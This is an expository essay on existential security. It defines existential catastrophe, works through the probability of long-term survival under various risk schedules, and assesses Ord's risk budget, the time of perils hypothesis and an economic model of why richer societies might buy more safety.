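# Existential security: what it means for a civilization to be lastingly safe, and which end states would qualify

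## Existential risk and the arithmetic of long survival

Existential security is a condition in which a civilization has lasting protection from extinction and from every other permanent loss of its prospects. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that the human species is about 200,000 years old, that the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions more years, and that within the last century people acquired the power to cut that future off. Surviving the present century solves only a small part of this problem, because a civilization also has to survive the millions of centuries that follow.

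Philosophers disagree about what sort of civilization could be lastingly safe. Some propose a single world authority, and others a society that has already made nearly every discovery that could harm it. Other proposals include permanent institutions that machines would maintain and an open society that survives by correcting its own mistakes. Comparing these proposals requires a definition of existential catastrophe, which they are meant to prevent, and some elementary probability.

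### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The term "existential risk" goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which defines it as a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) specifies that the extinction must be premature and replaces "potential" with "potential for desirable future development". Ord more briefly defines existential risks as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential catastrophe as that destruction itself.

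Bostrom's definition includes the word "premature" because every civilization will end eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe. As the philosopher Hilary Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), a civilization that lasts as long as thermodynamics permits has suffered no catastrophe in a sense that could guide decisions. The word "desirable" brings in a value judgement, as Bostrom accepts, because nobody can say whether a rich and powerful future is a failure without some view of what makes a future good. He uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, whatever its biology, so it would not in itself be a disaster if our descendants evolved or redesigned themselves into another species.

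Writers often confuse existential risk with existential catastrophe. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* cites a paper on pandemics that assigns each outbreak of a certain kind a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk", which literally means a chance of causing a chance of catastrophe. It is clearer to use "existential catastrophe" for the event and "existential risk" for its probability, over a stated period or over all time.

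Extinction is the most obvious existential catastrophe. An asteroid 10 to 15 kilometres across struck the Yucatán 65 million years ago, when the dinosaurs died out, and a similar one could wipe us out. The loss would go far beyond the deaths. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the larger difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between 99% and 100% was very much larger, because civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth might support it for another billion. Bostrom estimates that a population of a billion, sustained for a billion years, would amount to at least 10^16 lives of normal length.

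That reasoning also applies to catastrophes with survivors. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave the example of a disaster that brings down civilization and ruins the environment so badly that people can never rebuild, and live as foragers for the rest of their history. This collapse is unrecoverable only if people can never rebuild. Survivors would probably rebuild eventually, so anyone who proposes such a scenario needs to explain why they could not. Bostrom suggests that the disaster might destroy a resource needed for recovery, that the gene pool might degenerate irreversibly, or that somebody might discover a way for tiny groups to bring down any civilization, and the knowledge might prove impossible to erase.

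Ord's other example for Fitch was "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime takes over the globe and holds everyone in extremely constrained lives with no way out. Civilization survives, perhaps with excellent technology, but as a dystopia. Such a regime is an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent. Bostrom classes a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as an endurable disaster, horrible as it would be, because humanity could recover. People living under a regime may not be able to tell whether it is permanent. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that advanced AI has made impossible to overthrow, where only the inner circle knows this and everyone else still has hope. She tentatively holds that the catastrophe happens at the takeover, even if the population only later learns that there is no way out.

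In Ord's account, all three cases lock the world into a bad set of futures: one without humans, one without civilization, or one with a civilization of little or no value. He doesn't specify how bad the set must be, beyond saying that most of humanity's potential has gone and very little remains. Greaves, who measures the loss in expected value (the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability), suggests a threshold of 90% but considers 50% reasonable too. This vagueness affects which outcomes count as existential catastrophes. Convergence Analysis quotes Ord's remark that an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress could itself be one, if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state. This could be true even if nobody suffered at the time. A society that gave up further progress to avoid extinction might therefore cause an existential catastrophe.

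Not everyone agrees that extinction would be enormously bad. Greaves notes that the claim is less secure if only effects on particular people matter, if reducing suffering matters far more than promoting happiness, or if humans do more harm to other animals than good to themselves. Someone with any of these views would probably still regard a permanent global tyranny as a catastrophe, and so have a use for the wider concept of existential risk.

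### Risk per century

Suppose that no existential catastrophe has happened by the start of a given century. The chance that one happens during it is the risk per century, written *r*; mathematicians call such a quantity a hazard rate. The chance of surviving the century is then 1 − *r*, and the chance of surviving *n* centuries is the product

S(n) = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ),

where r₁ is the risk in the first century, r₂ the risk in the second, and so on. The centuries need not be independent of one another for this to hold, because each rate already takes survival up to that point for granted. Total risk, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, is one minus the value that S(n) approaches as *n* runs to the end of the future.

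An extinction risk that looks negligible per year can be substantial per century. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, used an extinction probability of 0.1% a year in its calculations, which Bostrom notes amounts to 9.5% a century. If that annual risk never changed, humanity would survive about another thousand years on average.

If the risk per century, *r*, never changes, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁿ and the average wait for the catastrophe is 1/*r* centuries. At 1% a century, the average wait is 100 centuries, or 10,000 years, a twentieth of the time the species has already lasted. A few very long survivals raise this average, so the chance of having survived falls below half sooner, after 69 centuries. At 0.1% a century, the average wait is 1,000 centuries, and the chance of surviving that long is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰,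 or about 37%.

| Constant risk per century | Average wait | Survives 100 centuries | Survives 1,000 centuries | Survives 10,000 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 centuries | 37% | 0.004% | practically nil |
| 0.1% | 1,000 centuries | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 centuries | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Cutting a constant risk per century tenfold makes a civilization's expected survival only about ten times longer. Over an unlimited future, any constant risk above zero makes catastrophe certain. The real future is limited, so a low enough constant risk could suffice, but for a 90% chance of lasting the billion years (ten million centuries) that Parfit hoped for, the risk would have to stay at about one in 95 million per century throughout.

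A civilization can face low existential risk now without being lastingly safe. A government that reduced the risk to 0.1% a century would protect its own citizens and their grandchildren very well, but it would secure almost none of the long future unless its successors reduced the risk further.

Today's figure can also mislead in the other direction, because these probabilities are degrees of reasonable belief. Bostrom's example is the first atomic bomb test, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but the risk was real given what people knew at the time, and they had to decide on that basis. An observer might think it equally likely that humanity faces a constant 2% risk a century and that it faces none. Her estimate for the coming century is then 1%, the same as in the top row of the table, but her estimate of the chance that humanity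 never suffers a catastrophe is 50%, where the constant 1% gave zero. If humanity survives, her estimate of the rate will fall each century even if nobody has made the world safer, because survival is evidence that there is no risk. A figure for the present century alone therefore settles very little about total risk, and an argument about security has to address the rates for later centuries too.

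### State risks and step risks

What would change these rates depends partly on where the danger comes from. The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* says that Bostrom seems to have originated the distinction between these two kinds of risk in his book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. Asteroids are the standard example. If nobody can deflect them, the chance of a large impact by 2030 is higher than the chance of one by 2029. Bostrom puts collisions with bodies of a kilometre or more at about one every half a million years, or 0.02% a century, though it would probably take a larger body to cause extinction. A step risk comes from passing through a change, and its size generally does not depend on how long the change takes. The atomic test posed a step risk, which ended once the bomb had gone off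 without setting the air on fire. Some writers call this "transition risk" instead, including Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economic analysis that takes the two kinds of risk in turn.

A constant state risk multiplies the probability of survival by a factor below one every century, without end, while a step risk does so only once. A civilization that faces three dangerous changes, each with a 5% chance of ruin, has about an 86% chance of surviving all three, whether they take one century or a thousand. If the number of steps is finite and the state risks can be eliminated, a long future is possible even for a civilization whose present is very dangerous.

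There is always a reason to end a state risk quickly, but there is no general presumption for hurrying or delaying a step. The interesting cases are those in which a step would end a state risk. Suppose a civilization lives with a state risk of 0.1% a century, and a new technology would eliminate it but carries a 5% step risk. Waiting ten centuries to prepare adds about 1% in accumulated state risk, so waiting lowers the total risk if the preparation brings the step risk below about 4%. Waiting a hundred centuries adds 9.5%, which is more than the original step risk. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judges the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of the transition to it, which is a large part of why he regards rapid progress in computer hardware as undesirable.

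The EA Forum entry argues that most existential risk must lie in transitions, because natural hazards tend to be state risks, man-made hazards tend to be step risks, and the man-made share of existential risk is much larger. This inference seems too quick. Nuclear arsenals are man-made, but they pose a state risk, since the danger of all-out war lasts as long as the arsenals do. The series of steps may also never end. If each century brought a new invention with its own chance of ruin, the risks would add up just as a state risk does, and even a civilization that handled every invention with great skill would still face a constant rate of risk.

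### Two questions about security

An absorbing state is one that a system can enter but never leave, and extinction is the clearest example. The term comes from the theory of Markov chains, which describes systems that move between states with given probabilities.

Unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia are almost absorbing states too, although Ord counts a collapse as existential even where some remote chance of recovery remains. The arithmetic above applies to a civilization whose only absorbing states are bad ones, which it must avoid in every century for as long as it exists. Existential security would have to change that, and there are two ideas of how. A civilization might enter a condition so stable that the risk is practically zero from then on, a good counterpart to extinction. Or it might remain exposed in every century but reduce the risk fast enough that the total risk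 stays small.

The other question is whether a secure civilization must also be a good one, and if so, how good. A global tyranny that no rebellion, plague or asteroid could bring down would be about as safe from extinction as a society can get, but it would be an existential catastrophe under Ord's and Bostrom's definitions. Those definitions keep the worst worlds from counting as secure. They are much less clear about a society that is stable and tolerable but falls well short of what it could have become, because Ord leaves vague how much potential a society can lose before the loss is existential.

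## Ord's existential security as a limited budget of risk

Ord expects even a secure civilization to face some danger in every century. In chapter 7 of *The Precipice*, he calls existential security a place where existential risk "is low and stays low". The risk has to stay low for as long as the civilization could last.

### Preserving and protecting

Ord divides reaching security into two tasks. One is *preserving* humanity's potential, which means getting through the dangers of the next few decades. This includes direct work on the worst risks and on whatever increases them. Ord told Fitch that ruling out great-power war over the coming century would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk.

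*Protecting* that potential means setting up safeguards that will still work long after their builders have died. Ord compares preserving to fighting the latest fire, and protecting to making changes so that fire never again poses a serious threat. He thinks this will take major changes in norms and institutions. In the interview he suggested, for example, seats in the US Senate or the House of Lords for ombudspersons who would represent future generations. He thinks it would be enough to set humanity firmly on a course where people take each new risk seriously from the start and either manage or sidestep it, even if no one can foresee every danger now.

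The two tasks depend on each other. Suppose the risk is 10% this century, drops to 1% in the next, and falls by a tenth each century after that. The chance of surviving for ever is then about 81%. Halving either this century's risk or the risk in every later century raises it to 86%. But if the risk stayed at 1% in every later century, the chance of surviving for ever would be zero even if this century's risk were halved. Preserving work therefore raises that chance only if later risk falls, whether through deliberate protection or luck.

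Ord proposes a strategy for humanity in three phases. The first is reaching existential security. The second is the long reflection, a period in which people work out what future to aim for, and the third is achieving that future. Ord puts security first because the other questions can wait. A secure civilization would have a vast amount of time to decide how to govern other planets or whether to redesign the human body.

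The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Existential security* defines the term as "a stable state of negligible existential risk" and describes protecting as making eventual failure impossible. Ord uses similar language in places, but his detailed account allows for some risk in every century and would count a civilization as secure partly because of the trend in its risk.

### Other meanings of the term

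The term "existential security" is slightly older than Ord's book. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018), the philosopher William MacAskill described a state in which existential or extinction risks are down to "basically zero" and people can spend thousands of years on moral questions. He used the term itself that September in the Future of Life Institute's *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*, where he said the first stage was to bring extinction risks down to basically zero and so reach a position of "kind of existential security". This standard requires a lower level of risk than Ord's but covers fewer kinds of risk, since Ord also counts unrecoverable collapse and dystopia.

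In international relations, "existential security" refers to a way of making policy. Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, proposed a framework for security policy centered on the survival of humanity. He argued that governments could make man-made threats to civilization worse by approaching them as matters of national security, which protects a state rather than humankind as a whole. Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*, describes Sears's framework as the first account within the study of existential risk of how scholars might define security explicitly and use the definition to guide policy. A government could fully adopt the framework while humanity remained in great danger, so it is not security in Ord's sense.

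Sociologists use "existential security" to mean the feeling that one can take survival for granted. In *Sacred and Secular*, Norris and Inglehart base a theory of secularization on it, arguing that religion tends to weaken where people feel this way. Someone with a steady income and a good hospital nearby may well have this feeling, regardless of the chance of nuclear war.

### A budget for the whole future

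Ord calls zero risk an impossible target and thinks that attempts to reach it may well be counterproductive. It is impossible partly for a physical reason. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, point out that no finite precaution can guard against every random event, including absurd ones such as a person's body spontaneously collapsing into a black hole. Ord told Fitch that institutions that took to heart the idea that we can never fail, even once, might overreach and diminish humanity's potential in some other way without anyone noticing. For example, a world government might do this by permanently banning most of biology to prevent engineered plagues.

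So Ord proposes a budget. Humanity would accept a certain total risk over its entire future and parcel it out among the generations as a resource that nobody can renew. In his example the risk is 1% in the first century and falls by a tenth in each century after that, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on without end. The chance of surviving all of these centuries is

0.99 × 0.991 × 0.9919 × … ≈ 90.46%.

An endless series of risks therefore gives a total risk of only 9.54%. Adding the risks together (1% + 0.9% + 0.81% + …) gives exactly 10%, which is the starting risk divided by the fraction by which it falls each century. The sum slightly overstates the total risk because it counts the later risks in full, even though the civilization might not survive to face them.

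*Survival Strategies*, by the mathematician David Eubanks (2008), asks what it would take for anything to last forever, whether a civilization or the data on a hard drive. Its measure of "years at risk" is helpful for comparing schedules like Ord's. This is the time something would have to spend at its initial level of risk to face the same total danger as in its whole future. For Ord's schedule it is about ten centuries, so all of time after the first century is only about as dangerous as another nine centuries at 1%.

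The chance of surviving forever depends heavily on both the starting level of risk and how fast it declines. If the risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth of its current level each century, the chance is 36%. If it starts at 1% but falls by only a hundredth of its current level each century, the chance is 37%.

Ord's schedule is also more demanding than it looks. More than half of the total risk falls within the first seven centuries. By the hundredth century, the risk has to be about one in 3.4 million, and all later centuries combined can add less than three in a million. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural existential risk to humanity is below one in 870,000 a year, or roughly 0.01% a century, based on the record of large natural catastrophes and how long mammal species usually last. Ord's schedule drops below that upper bound in the 44th century. The true natural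 risk may be much smaller, but the risk the schedule allows keeps falling towards zero, so a civilization that followed it would eventually have to reduce natural risks too, however carefully it handled its own inventions.

The comparison with a budget is imperfect because overspending leaves a household poorer, whereas a civilization that takes a 5% risk of catastrophe and survives is no worse off afterwards, provided it suffered no other damage. Its chance of surviving the remaining centuries is the same as if it had never taken the risk. Each generation can therefore ignore the risks its ancestors took and allow itself a fresh 1%. If every generation does so, the risk stays constant and catastrophe is eventually certain. Ord's budget works only if people keep to a plan their predecessors made, which may be why he emphasizes patience and prudence so much.

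### When survival for ever is possible

Many other schedules would also work. If the risk in every century is below 1, the chance of surviving for ever is above zero exactly when the sum of the risks, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, is finite.

Suppose the risks in each century add up to a finite sum, say 3. After enough centuries, the risks still to come add up to less than a half. The chance of a catastrophe from then on cannot exceed that remainder, so a civilization that gets this far has at least an even chance of surviving forever. It also has some chance of getting this far, because it has to survive only a limited number of centuries, none of which is certain to destroy it. Its overall chance of surviving forever is the product of these two chances, which is above zero.

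If the sum of the risks is infinite, we can divide the future into infinitely many stretches, each long enough for its risks to add up to at least 1. The chance of surviving one stretch is at most about 37%, because 1 − r is never larger than e^(−r), and e^(−1) is about 0.37. Each stretch multiplies the civilization's chance of survival by 37% or less, so that chance shrinks towards zero.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the same condition for a risk that varies continuously. If X is the area under the curve of risk over time, the chance of surviving for ever is e^(−X), which is above zero if and only if X is finite. They take this to mean, roughly, that the world must be on track to grow ever safer. The risk can still rise for a while. A few centuries at 5% risk do not rule out surviving for ever, but an endless series of them does, even if a million safe centuries separate each one from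 the next.

Humanity's chance of surviving for ever can be zero even if the risk per century falls towards zero, because the risk may fall too slowly. Suppose that the risk in century *n* is 1%/*n*, giving 1%, 0.5%, 0.33%, 0.25% and so on. At first this falls much faster than Ord's schedule. But the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, since every tenfold increase in the number of terms adds about 2.3. The sum of the risks is therefore infinite, and the chance of surviving for ever is zero.

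In Sandberg and Armstrong's analysis, this schedule is on the border between finite and infinite total risk. When risk falls in proportion to 1/*n*^α, the total is finite for any α above 1 and infinite when α is 1. Changing the risk from 1%/*n* to 1%/*n*^1.1 raises the chance of surviving forever from zero to about 90%.

People could not easily tell which kind of schedule they were living under. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology becomes more dangerous over time while separate safety measures improve. The risk at time *t* is (1 + *t*)^(*k*−2), where a higher *k* means that the danger from technology grows faster. The risk falls steadily towards zero whether *k* is slightly below 1 or slightly above it, but the total risk over all time is finite in the first case and infinite in the second.

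A catastrophe that is certain to happen eventually can also take an extremely long time to arrive. A civilization whose risk in century *n* is 1%/*n* has about a 79% chance of surviving ten billion centuries, and that chance does not fall to a half until about 7 × 10²⁹ centuries. Throughout its first 1.2 million years, it is more likely to be alive than a civilization on Ord's schedule.

### Falling risk and near-zero risk

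Ord says his example gives humanity a better than 90% chance of reaching some external limit, such as the death of the last stars. But if such a limit exists, it is less clear why the risk has to keep falling.

The researcher Michael Aird gives a counterexample. Suppose the limit lies a trillion years ahead, and humanity gets existential risk down to 1 in 100 trillion a year but never reduces it further. The total risk over the trillion years is about 1%, much less than on Ord's schedule.

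| Risk in century *n* | Survives 100 centuries | Survives a trillion years | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 37% | practically nil | 0 |
| 1%/*n* | 95% | 79% | 0 |
| 1%/*n*^1.1 | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Ord's schedule | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1%/*n*² | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Aird's constant risk (one in a trillion per century) | practically certain | 99% | 0 |

The best schedule over a trillion years is one that would make catastrophe certain if the future were endless. The finite-sum rule identifies the schedules that permit survival forever, but the chance of surviving a limited future depends only on how large the sum has grown by the end. A flat risk very close to zero can keep the sum small, and so can a larger risk that falls fast enough.

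A civilization could also combine the two. It could follow Ord's schedule until the risk falls to Aird's level, after about 22,000 years, and then hold the risk steady for a trillion years. Those trillion years would add about one percentage point to the total risk.

A civilization with a longer future must reduce its risk further before it can safely stop. To keep the total risk at 1%, a constant risk has to be about one in a billion per century if the future lasts a billion years, and one in a trillion if it lasts a trillion. A civilization that doesn't know the length of its future would have to plan for the longest one it thinks plausible, or keep reducing the risk.

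Ord's phrase "low and stays low" covers both a falling risk and a constant one near zero, as long as the total risk is small. He sets no threshold for the total, and speaks of reducing it by as many percentage points as possible. His example leaves almost a one in ten chance of catastrophe, which is high for a civilization that is meant to have reached safety.

### Whether constant effort is enough

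Ord gives two reasons why cutting the risk by a tenth every century, without end, may be easier than it sounds. If each century's dangers were unrelated to those of the century before, people would apparently have to work harder and harder. First, however, some work lowers the risk in many centuries at once, such as research on existential risk, institutions that manage it, and the growth of prudence and patience in the wider culture. The benefits accumulate, so a constant amount of effort could produce a falling risk. Second, there may be only a limited number of new man-made dangers, for instance because technology reaches a ceiling.

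Accumulating protection makes a falling risk plausible, but the risk also has to fall fast enough. Suppose each century adds the same amount of protection and none of it wears out. If every addition removes a tenth of the remaining risk, constant effort produces Ord's schedule. But perhaps doubling the accumulated protection only halves the risk. Constant effort then produces risks of 1%, 0.5%, 0.33% and so on per century, which is the 1%/*n* schedule, and catastrophe is certain over an endless future.

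The outlook is worse still if protection wears out. If 5% of it decays each century, the total levels off at twenty centuries' worth of work. Under the same halving rule, the risk then stops falling at 0.05% a century, which gives an average wait of 200,000 years before a catastrophe. Knowledge might decay more slowly, but institutions and habits of prudence need constant upkeep.

Adding backup copies is one way to cut risk by a fixed fraction each time. Suppose something exists in *N* copies, each with a chance μ of being destroyed in a given period, and the survivors promptly replace any that are lost. If the copies fail independently, the chance of losing all of them in the same period is μ^*N*. Eubanks calculates that if each copy has a 50% chance of lasting a year, starting with one copy and adding another each year gives a 29% chance that at least one copy will always survive.

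Sandberg and Armstrong prove that much slower growth is enough, because the number of copies needs to grow only with the logarithm of time. Suppose a civilization consists of separate settlements, each with a 10% risk of destruction per century. It starts with one and adds another whenever its age has grown fivefold, in the 5th century, the 25th, the 125th and so on. Each stage lasts five times as long as the one before, but the civilization's risk per century is ten times lower, so its risk per stage halves. This civilization has a 44% chance of surviving forever, and after a trillion years it needs only fifteen settlements. If it adds a settlement only when its age has grown tenfold, each stage is ten times as long, which cancels out the tenfold drop in risk per century. The risk per stage then never shrinks, and the civilization is certain to perish eventually.

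These calculations assume that the settlements fail independently. Eubanks notes that any constant chance of losing everything at once, such as a giant comet hitting a planet that holds all the copies, brings the chance of lasting forever back to zero. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such shared risks to dominate in practice, and add that a large collection of backups might attract terrorists. Distance between settlements protects against comets but may do much less against a war between them or a permanent tyranny that spreads to all of them.

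A civilization needs foresight to survive shared dangers. According to Eubanks, a species can learn by trial and error because some of its varied members survive each disaster, but a single entity has to predict its environment well enough to avoid death, and has to keep getting better at it. Humanity is like the single entity when it faces an existential risk. Ord told Fitch that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe and do better next time.

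This also makes the budget very hard to check. Ord remarks that measuring a 1% probability by experiment might take a thousand trials, ten of them with bad outcomes. Nobody can run such trials on a civilization, so every figure in the budget must rest on reasoning from indirect evidence. By the hundredth century of Ord's schedule, the risk should be about one in 3.4 million. Ten thousand years of survival would do little to confirm that figure, because a civilization with a constant risk of one in a thousand per century would have a 90% chance of surviving as long.

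## The claim that a time of perils will end

Ord's example of a secure civilization starts with a 1% risk per century. In *The Precipice* he estimates the risk humanity faces by 2100 at one in six, so his hope of security depends on a large fall in risk. Many writers on existential risk expect such a fall. They think humanity is passing through a short period of unusual danger, and that a long period of safety will follow if it survives.

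### From Sagan to Ord

The phrase "time of perils" comes from *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), in which the astronomer Carl Sagan imagines the same history unfolding on many planets. Life appears, intelligence evolves, and science soon gives a species the power to save or take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilizations limit how they use this power and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others, less lucky or less prudent, perish. Sagan thought the underlying problem was that humanity had gained power without the wisdom to match.

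Derek Parfit made a similar claim in *On What Matters* (2011). He called the present the hinge of history and thought that humanity will survive its most dangerous and decisive period if people act wisely over the next few centuries. This is partly a claim about influence, since a century could be decisive without being dangerous, for instance if it fixed the values of every later one.

Risk would have to fall a long way, because Ord's estimate of total existential risk over the next century is more than 1,600 times his estimate of natural risk, which is about one in 10,000. In 2020 he gave roughly a three-quarters chance that we live at such a hinge. He reasoned that risk can't keep rising with technology for long, because it would destroy us within a few centuries, and that we could go on to flourish if we brought it down again. This argument shows that a civilization must reduce its risk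 to last long, but not that humanity is likely to do so.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses "time of perils hypothesis" for the view that humanity faces a few centuries of high risk and, if it survives them, much lower risk afterwards. People who hold this view often merge three claims: that risk is high now, that it will fall, and that it will fall far enough and fast enough to keep the sum of all future risks finite. The usual evidence for high risk now is that new technologies are more destructive than any before them. Thorstad points out that this could equally suggest that risk will keep rising, since future technology will probably be far more powerful than ours.

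Risk could also fall a long way without its total over all future centuries being finite. If it dropped tomorrow to Ord's figure for natural risk and stayed there, humanity could expect to last about another million years, but catastrophe would still be certain over an endless future. Even if the total were finite, long-term survival could be unlikely. If risk started at one in six and fell by 10% each century, as in Ord's schedule, it would take about 70 centuries to reach the natural level, and the chance of surviving forever would be only 17%. If it halved every century instead, that chance would be 70%.

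### How far and how fast risk must fall

Thorstad asks how valuable it is to reduce existential risk. In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the risk per century, *r*, never changes. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like ours, and at 0.1% it is worth 999.

In this model, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* without affecting later risk is worth *fv*, where *v* is the value of one century, regardless of how high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk prevents catastrophe ten times as often as halving a 2% risk, but the future it saves is correspondingly shorter. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one extra century. Pessimists therefore can't show that reducing risk has astronomical value just by pointing out how high the risk is. Thorstad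 thinks their best option is to argue that risk will fall later.

So he considers a civilization that faces risk *r* for *N* centuries and a lower constant risk from then on. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is now worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × V(safe),

where V(safe) is the expected value of a future at the lower risk. The first term can never exceed *v*, so nearly all the value has to come from the second, which depends on the chance of surviving the other perilous centuries and on how long the safe period is likely to last. Thorstad works out what a 10% cut is worth, in centuries of human life, if the perilous risk is 20% per century:

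| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(His text attaches the figure of 160 to a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula gives 160 only at 0.01%.)

A long perilous period ruins the case because few civilizations would survive it. At 20% risk per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is 11%, and the chance of surviving fifty is about one in 70,000. The later risk must also be very low, or there is little future to save. Risk need not drop in a single step, and Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to more complicated patterns. But anyone arguing for a time of perils has to explain why risk would fall by several orders of magnitude, and why it would do so soon.

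### Why a richer society might buy more safety

The most developed explanation of why a time of perils would end comes from economics. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept Thorstad's complaint that people have mostly asserted the time of perils hypothesis without a strong defence. Their 2024 model is based on the idea that safety is a luxury, so people will give up more for it as they grow richer.

In this model, technology determines the most that society could consume, *A*, which grows at a constant rate. A planner chooses the fraction *x* that society does consume. It gives up the rest for safety, either by spending on such things as pandemic detection or by banning profitable but risky processes. The annual risk of catastrophe is

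δ = *b* × *A*^α × *x*^β,

where *b* is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises the risk, and β measures how strongly restraint lowers it. If α is 1 and β is 2, doubling the level of technology doubles the risk, while halving *x* cuts the risk to a quarter.

Since consumption *C* equals *A* × *x*, we can also write the risk as *b* × *A*^(α−β) × *C*^β. At any given level of technology, more consumption means more risk. But if β is greater than α, a society that held its consumption constant and devoted all further growth to safety would become steadily safer. If β is not greater than α, doing this would not reduce the risk, and people could avoid eventual catastrophe only by letting their consumption shrink towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard that as another way of destroying civilization.

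Even where safety is affordable, the planner has to want it. That depends on a number γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. An extra unit is worth *C*^(−γ), so increasing consumption by 1% brings a benefit proportional to *C*^(1−γ). It also increases the risk by β%, which matters more the more valuable the future of civilization is. Once the planner has begun to buy safety, the best policy balances these two effects:

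*C*^(1−γ) = β × δ × *V*,

where *V* is the expected value of civilization's future.

In a poor society, extra consumption is highly valuable and the future is worth less, so the planner at first spends nothing on safety and risk rises with technology. Later, if γ is above 1, the left side of the equation shrinks as consumption grows, while *V* levels off, so the risk δ has to shrink too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economists' term for something, such as pollution, that first rises and then falls as a country gets richer.

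If β is greater than α, the chance of surviving forever is above zero exactly when γ is above 1, however little the planner cares about the distant future. An impatient planner puts a lower value on *V* and so tolerates more risk at each stage, but the risk still eventually falls exponentially.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which humanity, starting from today, has about a 65% chance of surviving forever. Technology grows by 2% a year, the planner discounts the future at 2% a year, α is 1, β is 2 and γ is 1.5. They set the other figures so that today's risk is about 0.1% a year. Risk rises for roughly another 25 years, to a little under 0.2% a year, and then starts to fall. In the long run it falls by 0.4% a year, or about a third per century, much faster than on Ord's schedule.

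The sacrifices in this example are enormous. In the long run consumption grows by 0.8% a year, but the fraction of potential consumption that people enjoy shrinks by 1.2% a year. After a thousand years, people would consume about 3,000 times as much as when they began to buy safety, but less than a hundred-thousandth of what they could.

Changing γ alone can make catastrophe certain. If γ is 1, the annual risk approaches 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of years since the model began. Risk then falls towards zero, but too slowly for its sum over all years to be finite. Each time *t* grows tenfold, the civilization's chance of having survived drops to about a tenth of what it was. If γ is 0.5, risk settles at 0.5% a year, so the civilization can expect to last another 200 years. The planner accepts this risk because further consumption never loses enough of its appeal.

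Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ to 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics, and other evidence they cite also puts it above 1. But economists estimate γ from people with present-day incomes. The model has to apply it to people thousands of times richer, and nobody has observed how much such people would give up to be slightly safer.

Technology also has to keep advancing. If it stopped, the planner would settle on a constant level of safety, and the constant risk that remained would eventually bring catastrophe. Slow growth may not be enough either, since with the figures above technology would have to grow faster than the fifth power of time. This is hard to reconcile with Ord's suggestion that a ceiling on technology might help by limiting the number of new dangers. A ceiling would help if most of the danger came from inventing technologies, but in this model it comes from having them.

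Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider a model in which faster invention raises the risk. Risk can still rise and then fall, but only if restraint is strong enough to offset both the level of technology and the pace of change. If there were no other source of danger, a complete halt would be safest in this model. But in the abstract of their paper's December 2025 version, they argue that stagnation is not perfectly safe if any risky technology already exists, and that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. The gains can be modest, though, as in their 2024 example, where a sudden ten-year leap in technology today raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

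### Whether real societies would buy it

Thorstad considers this probably the best argument for the time of perils hypothesis, but he was responding to a 2020 version that Aschenbrenner wrote alone. In that version, risk rises with consumption and falls with the output of a separate safety sector. Thorstad objects that most pessimists fear engineered pandemics and rogue artificial intelligence, which come from advances in technology and not primarily from consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their newer model withstands his criticism, and in it technology does raise risk directly.

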